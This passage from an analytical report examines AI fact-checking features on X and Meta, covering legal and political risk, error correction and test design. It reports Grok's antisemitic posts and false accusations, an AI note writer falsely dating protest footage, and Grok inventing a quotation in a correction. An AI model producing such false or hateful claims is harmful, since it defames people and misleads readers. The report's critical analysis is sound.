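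The German cases moved faster than the American ones. Campact got its order within seven weeks of Grok's reply, while Keene's case was still at an early stage after more than a year. But Campact won an injunction, not damages, and the court valued the dispute at only €10,000. For a large platform, the harder part may be obeying the order, because a model can make the same false claim in many different words.

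The five countries in Meta's Threads test include neither the United States nor any EU member. Meta may have been worried about lawsuits or regulators, or it may have wanted to start with smaller markets.

### The political cost of a verdict

In the United States, it is harder for politicians than for private citizens to win a defamation suit, so a platform faces more legal risk from a false claim about a private citizen. But even a true claim about a president carries more political risk, because politicians can hold hearings, threaten new laws or tell their supporters that the company is biased.

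User-written notes reduce this political risk. Meta allows them on posts by politicians and by its own executives, and stresses that they are written and rated by contributors, "not by Meta or a small group of fact-checkers". If a senator objects to a note, Meta can point out that people from both sides approved it, which it could not do for a reply from an account called Meta AI.

Even a fair checker may flag one party more often, so better accuracy wouldn't stop politicians from calling it biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment suggests that this accusation can weaken the feature even when the politician doesn't show that any of its answers are wrong.

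These accusations can also come up in court. Starbuck says Google's AI generated an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. A chatbot may generate such a statement because of how it was questioned, as Google argued, but the Delaware judge allowed it to count as possible support for actual malice until the parties can examine the evidence.

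Meta chose Saudi Arabia for its public test. Restrictions on speech there could make the country a poor candidate for user-written notes under the factors Meta listed. A chatbot can answer without exposing a local contributor to punishment, but the government could still pressure Meta over an unwelcome verdict.

### What a platform gains and loses

The commercial case for a chatbot is fairly clear. Ammon News reports that Meta wants to keep people in its apps and discourage them from turning to ChatGPT or Gemini. People who leave Threads to check a post may not come back for a while, and Meta AI lets them check it without leaving.

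EMARKETER, which analyses the advertising industry, points out that Meta can also learn what users care about right now from the questions they ask its chatbot, and this could improve ad targeting. Its examples include users asking where to stream a film or requesting links to brands mentioned on Threads. Such questions can lead to a sale, which is rare when a user asks whether a post is true. A company could therefore profit from a chatbot that explains posts without ever encouraging it to judge whether they are true.

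Verdicts could even cost a platform money if they annoyed the people who post and advertise there. Meta's rules for notes seem designed to avoid this. A note doesn't reduce a post's reach or lead to penalties for its author, because Meta says notes should inform people, not punish them. Users also can't add notes to advertisements. Meta doesn't explain this exclusion in its request to the Board, so protecting advertisers is only a plausible motive.

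The exclusion matters because advertisements can be more harmful than ordinary posts. An explanation feature could have warned people about the penny-stock ads in the Bouck case before they invested. But if Meta's own chatbot labelled an ad a scam and Meta kept running it, victims could use the warning as evidence that the company knew. The judge in Bouck was already unimpressed by Meta's defence that software, not a person, had reviewed the ads, and wrote that Meta "does not now get to claim it had no idea". Goldman criticises him for not considering carefully enough when a machine can be said to know something.

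The cost of running the model is a minor obstacle compared with these risks if the feature explains posts only when users ask, but it would be a serious one if the feature explained every post.

### Caution or avoidance

Meta has good reasons to be careful. Chatbots still make mistakes about breaking news, readers tend to believe them, and a public mistake about a person can keep spreading after a correction. X moved faster, and Grok's antisemitic posts and false accusations show the risk. A slow test in a few countries also lets a company find problems before hundreds of millions of people see them. The law is another reason for caution, because an appeal court could still change the rules a platform designed its feature around.

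However, legal risk hasn't stopped companies from publishing AI answers when they have a strong business reason. Google has kept AI Overviews running through several lawsuits, and X kept Grok's public replies after the Hamburg order. Meta itself put an AI account that nobody could block into a public feed. Concern about what its AI might say is therefore unlikely to be the only reason Meta is reluctant to offer public fact-checks.

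Private chats don't solve the legal problem either. A false statement can be defamatory even if only one other person reads it, and the Delaware court accepted two unnamed readers of Google's answers as enough for some of the claims to proceed. Private answers limit the damage from mistakes, but they also hide those mistakes from journalists and researchers. A company could therefore choose this design either to avoid harm or to avoid criticism.

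The evidence can't show which motive matters more to Meta, and both probably play a part. Caution is most justified for automatic verdicts on people and breaking news. It is much less justified for quoting an existing fact-check word for word, which is probably both the safest option legally and one of the most accurate. In the United States, however, Meta has stopped paying for the fact-checks that such a feature would need.

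## Correcting errors and testing the feature

Any explanation feature will sometimes be wrong. The platform then has to find the wrong answer, replace it, tell the people who saw it and give the post's author a way to object. A case from October 2025 shows that drafts need the same care as published answers.

### The "No Kings" draft

On 18 October 2025, people across the United States joined "No Kings" protests against President Trump. The news channel MSNBC showed aerial footage of a large crowd on Boston Common, and clips of it spread on X. An AI note writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a Community Note claiming that the video in one of these posts came from a 2017 protest. Copeland, Ma and Malhotra of the BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, reported that none of the note's three links supported this.

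The footage was genuine. Lead Stories compared landmarks and found that the 2017 protest had taken place in a different part of the park. PolitiFact found that four Boston television stations had aired similar footage on the day of the protest.

Raters never approved the draft, so it didn't appear under the post. But Community Notes contributors can see unapproved notes, and screenshots of this one spread widely. Grok also repeated the false date many times, apparently because it had used the draft as a source. On 19 October, Senator Ted Cruz asked on X, "Why are Dems dishonestly sending around a video from 2017". Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) traces Cruz's post, which later disappeared, to the screenshots.

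Some people mistook the draft for careful human research. The opinion column *Case history of a Suzanne Downing lie* (Cole, 2025) quotes an Alaskan commentator who credited "Community notes researchers" with using reverse image searches to match the footage to 2017. BBC Verify did run such searches and found no copy from before the protest. By Monday morning, two days after the protest, people had shared the commentator's video more than 700 times.

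Grok eventually corrected itself and began citing BBC Verify. Zesty Walnut Grackle also acknowledged its error, with a screenshot of its own draft. The commentator had not retracted the claim when Cole wrote the column.

The bridging algorithm worked as intended here, but the draft still did harm. A clearer label would probably not have helped much, because the screenshots already included the words "Not shown on X. Needs ratings". Hiding AI drafts from contributors until the evidence passes an automatic check would be safer. When a draft cites a page to show that a picture is old, X's Community Writer now checks that the page contains the same picture. That check would probably have stopped this draft. Grok should also ignore the conclusions of unapproved notes, though it could still follow their links.

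### Finding and replacing wrong answers

A platform can look for wrong answers by rechecking a post whenever a user complains, a new fact-check appears or the feature gives two people contradictory answers. These signals mostly catch mistakes about popular posts, so staff should also check a random sample of answers every week.

Testers should also check corrected answers for new errors. In Full Fact's 2026 trial, Grok correctly answered that Britain's prime minister hadn't banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the country, but attributed a made-up quotation to Mamdani. After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped the quotation but wrongly claimed that Mamdani wasn't the mayor of New York. A test for only the original error would have counted this as a successful correction.

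The platform should mark the old answer as withdrawn and link it to the new one. If it deleted the old answer instead, people who had read it might never learn that it was wrong, and researchers would lose the record.

A correction also has to reach copies of the post. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, when the company's systems detect identical or nearly identical posts within one of its apps, it asks contributors whether a note belongs on those too. A platform could use similar matching to find screenshots of its own incorrect explanations.

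### Telling people who saw the mistake

On 8 July 2026, Musk announced that X would send a chat message to anyone who had interacted with a post that was later corrected. Social Media Today pointed out that X already notified these users. The site had reported the first such alerts in February 2023, for people who had replied to, liked or retweeted a post that later got a note. The main change is therefore the use of chat messages, which may be harder to ignore. X had launched the messages by 1 August, according to the Saudi news site Akhbaar24's *X Alerts Users Who Interact With Fake Posts* (translated title).

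The existing alerts are slow. X sends them only after a helpful note has been visible for 24 hours, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*. ISD found that misleading posts waited a median of more than 15 hours for such a note, so a typical alert would arrive at least 39 hours after the post. The delay helps X avoid sending alerts it would later have to correct, since a note can lose its helpful status as more ratings come in. But most of the sharing may be over by then. Engadget cites a May 2026 study of 237,180 posts with notes and their reposts, which found that notes reduced further spread but often came too late for the early, most viral stage.

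When a note appears on a post, Meta also notifies some of the people who had already reposted the post, commented on it or requested a note. Neither company designed its alerts to reach everyone who only read the post.

An explanation feature could do better, because the platform can record who opened each answer and message those people directly if the verdict changes. The message should contain the corrected answer, since many people won't click a link. It could go out as soon as staff confirm the mistake, without waiting for ratings. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a later correction reversed the effect of a misleading conversation, so these messages could undo much of the harm if people read them.

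### Letting the author object

X and Meta both let people ask for another review of a note on their own posts. X also lets anyone report a note that breaks its rules, but its staff can't edit notes.

Meta says it notifies a post's author when a note appears, and the author can fill in a form if the note seems unhelpful or irrelevant. Different contributors then review the note, which stays up during the review and comes down if they agree with the author. Meta locks a note's status after two weeks and doesn't explain whether an author can still get it removed after that, for example when new evidence emerges.

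This procedure would work less well for an AI's verdict, because the reviewers judge whether a note is helpful, while an author falsely accused of lying needs someone to check the facts. The author should be able to submit evidence, and a person who wasn't involved in the first answer should decide the appeal. Fact-checkers' ratings on Meta can also be appealed in countries where that programme still operates.

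It is harder to decide whether the verdict should stay visible during the review. If every objection hid it, people who post falsehoods would always object, but if it always stayed up, an honest author could be falsely accused during the post's most important hours. A reasonable compromise would be to hide the verdict immediately if its cited source doesn't support it, and otherwise to leave it up with a notice that the author disputes it. The lawsuits against Google over ignored complaints suggest that platforms also have a legal reason to answer objections quickly.

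### A test plan

A platform can begin testing without showing readers anything. Meta is doing this with Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, where people can sign up as contributors but Meta doesn't yet publish notes. X has a test mode for AI note writers that keeps their notes out of public view.

The test needs a random sample of posts, to show what would happen if the feature checked everything, and a sample of posts that users have questioned, to show how well it would answer requests. Both samples must include true posts to reveal false alarms. If a rumour appears in 50 posts, the test should count it once, because the feature would probably make the same mistake each time.

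At least three fact-checkers should then rate each post independently, without seeing the AI's answer, which might influence them. They should record both what the evidence showed when the feature answered and what it shows now. Otherwise, a feature that correctly answered "not yet known" about a video on the first day of a war would lose points because reporters traced the video a week later.

The results should keep different kinds of error apart, as in this made-up example:

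| | Called true | Called false | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 457 true posts | 398 | 23 | 36 |
| 457 false posts | 46 | 320 | 91 |

The feature called 5% of the true posts false (false alarms) and 10% of the false posts true (misses). It abstained on 8% of the true posts and 20% of the false ones. Reporting only the overall accuracy of 79% would hide these differences. A platform could also raise that score to 91% just by leaving out the abstentions.

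### How many posts to test

The number of posts depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a simple random sample, the usual formula is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the expected error rate, *d* is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. To estimate an error rate of 5% to within two percentage points, the platform needs a sample of 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02², or about 457 posts.

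Each group that gets a separate figure needs 457 posts, so measuring false alarms takes 457 true posts and measuring misses takes 457 false ones. If half of the questioned posts are false, about 914 of them would supply both groups. But if only 2% of all posts are false, a random sample of 467 would contain about 457 true posts and only nine false ones. Finding 457 false posts at random would take nearly 23,000 posts, so random sampling is practical for measuring false alarms but very inefficient for measuring misses.

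Each language also needs its own groups. If the feature misses 20% of false posts instead of 5%, estimating the miss rate with the same precision requires 1,537 false posts.

Automatic checking needs a stricter test, because the earlier made-up example required a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. A platform would have to test about 3,000 true posts without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

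The cost is manageable. If each rating takes as long as R Street assumes it takes to write a note, three ratings on each of 914 posts would cost $50,000 to $300,000.

### When the fact-checkers disagree

The two-point margin covers only chance differences in which posts are sampled, not mistakes in the fact-checkers' ratings. Testing more posts won't remove those mistakes. Suppose the fact-checkers rate 457 posts as true, but 23 of them are really false. A perfect feature would call those 23 posts false, so its measured false-alarm rate would be 5%.

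If three fact-checkers rated every post and agreed with each other as often as those in Renault and colleagues' study (59.3% of the time), all three would agree on between 39% and 59% of the posts. A test that used only those posts would have a more reliable answer key, but it would leave out many of the hardest cases and make the feature look better than it is.

The platform should therefore report results separately for posts on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and posts on which only a majority agreed. It should also report how often the feature gave a confident verdict when the fact-checkers split. On those posts, describing the disagreement may be the best answer.

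### Measuring belief and sharing

Even accurate verdicts may have little effect on readers. To test this, the platform can randomly choose which users see the explanation under a post and compare them with users who see the same post without it. It can measure sharing directly and ask a random sample of each group whether they believe the claim. It should analyse true and false posts separately, and pay particular attention to true posts that the feature labelled false.

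This test needs far more people than the accuracy test needs posts. In Hegemann's simulated feed, labels reduced engagement with false posts by 1.8 percentage points from a baseline of 57.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, the platform would need about 12,000 independent observations in each group. A large network could collect these quickly.

If the platform randomises individual users, someone who sees the explanation may repeat it in a reply that the comparison group can read, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. The platform could randomise whole posts instead, but it would need many more posts. Withholding a correct warning can hurt people, so the experiment should exclude urgent cases such as scams and dangerous health advice.

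### What outsiders need to see

Companies have an interest in reporting good results, so outsiders should be able to repeat the analysis. They would need the post, the question, the full answer, the time, the model version, the system prompt and the sources the model retrieved, along with a record of later corrections, deletions and appeals. They would also need a random sample of posts that got no explanation, to check for any the feature missed.

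X publishes much of the equivalent data for Community Notes. It commits in its documentation to publishing all contributions daily, and the data are detailed enough to follow individual ratings. For example, Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2025) shows that at 23:44:50 UTC on 19 October 2025, a pseudonymous contributor rated as helpful and clear a note that linked to similar footage of the Boston protest. However, Silverman and Mantzarlis, who use the data to track AI notes, report that publication occasionally pauses without explanation.

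They also wrote in February 2026 that Meta and TikTok had copied Community Notes "without the data transparency". Meta has released some totals. Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* quotes Meta's 2025 figures of more than 70,000 contributors and 15,000 notes. Meta had published 6% of those notes. These totals can't show whether the published notes were accurate or whether raters blocked good ones.

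Even Meta's Oversight Board couldn't analyse how well the company's Community Notes programme worked. The Board's *Community Notes* explains that the general figures Meta provided in confidence weren't enough. Meta told the Board that it planned to release downloadable data comparable to X's, including the text of notes, ratings, status histories and requests. In September 2026, people could already browse published notes, but Meta was still working out how to share the data.

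X's open data also leaves out Grok's answers, though it covers notes. Researchers can collect Grok's public replies, but they can't see private conversations or most of what happened before an answer appeared. Publishing private questions would violate users' privacy, so a platform could release error rates for the answers and let independent auditors test the same version of the feature with their own questions. Full Fact is developing a benchmark for language models that could supply some of those questions.
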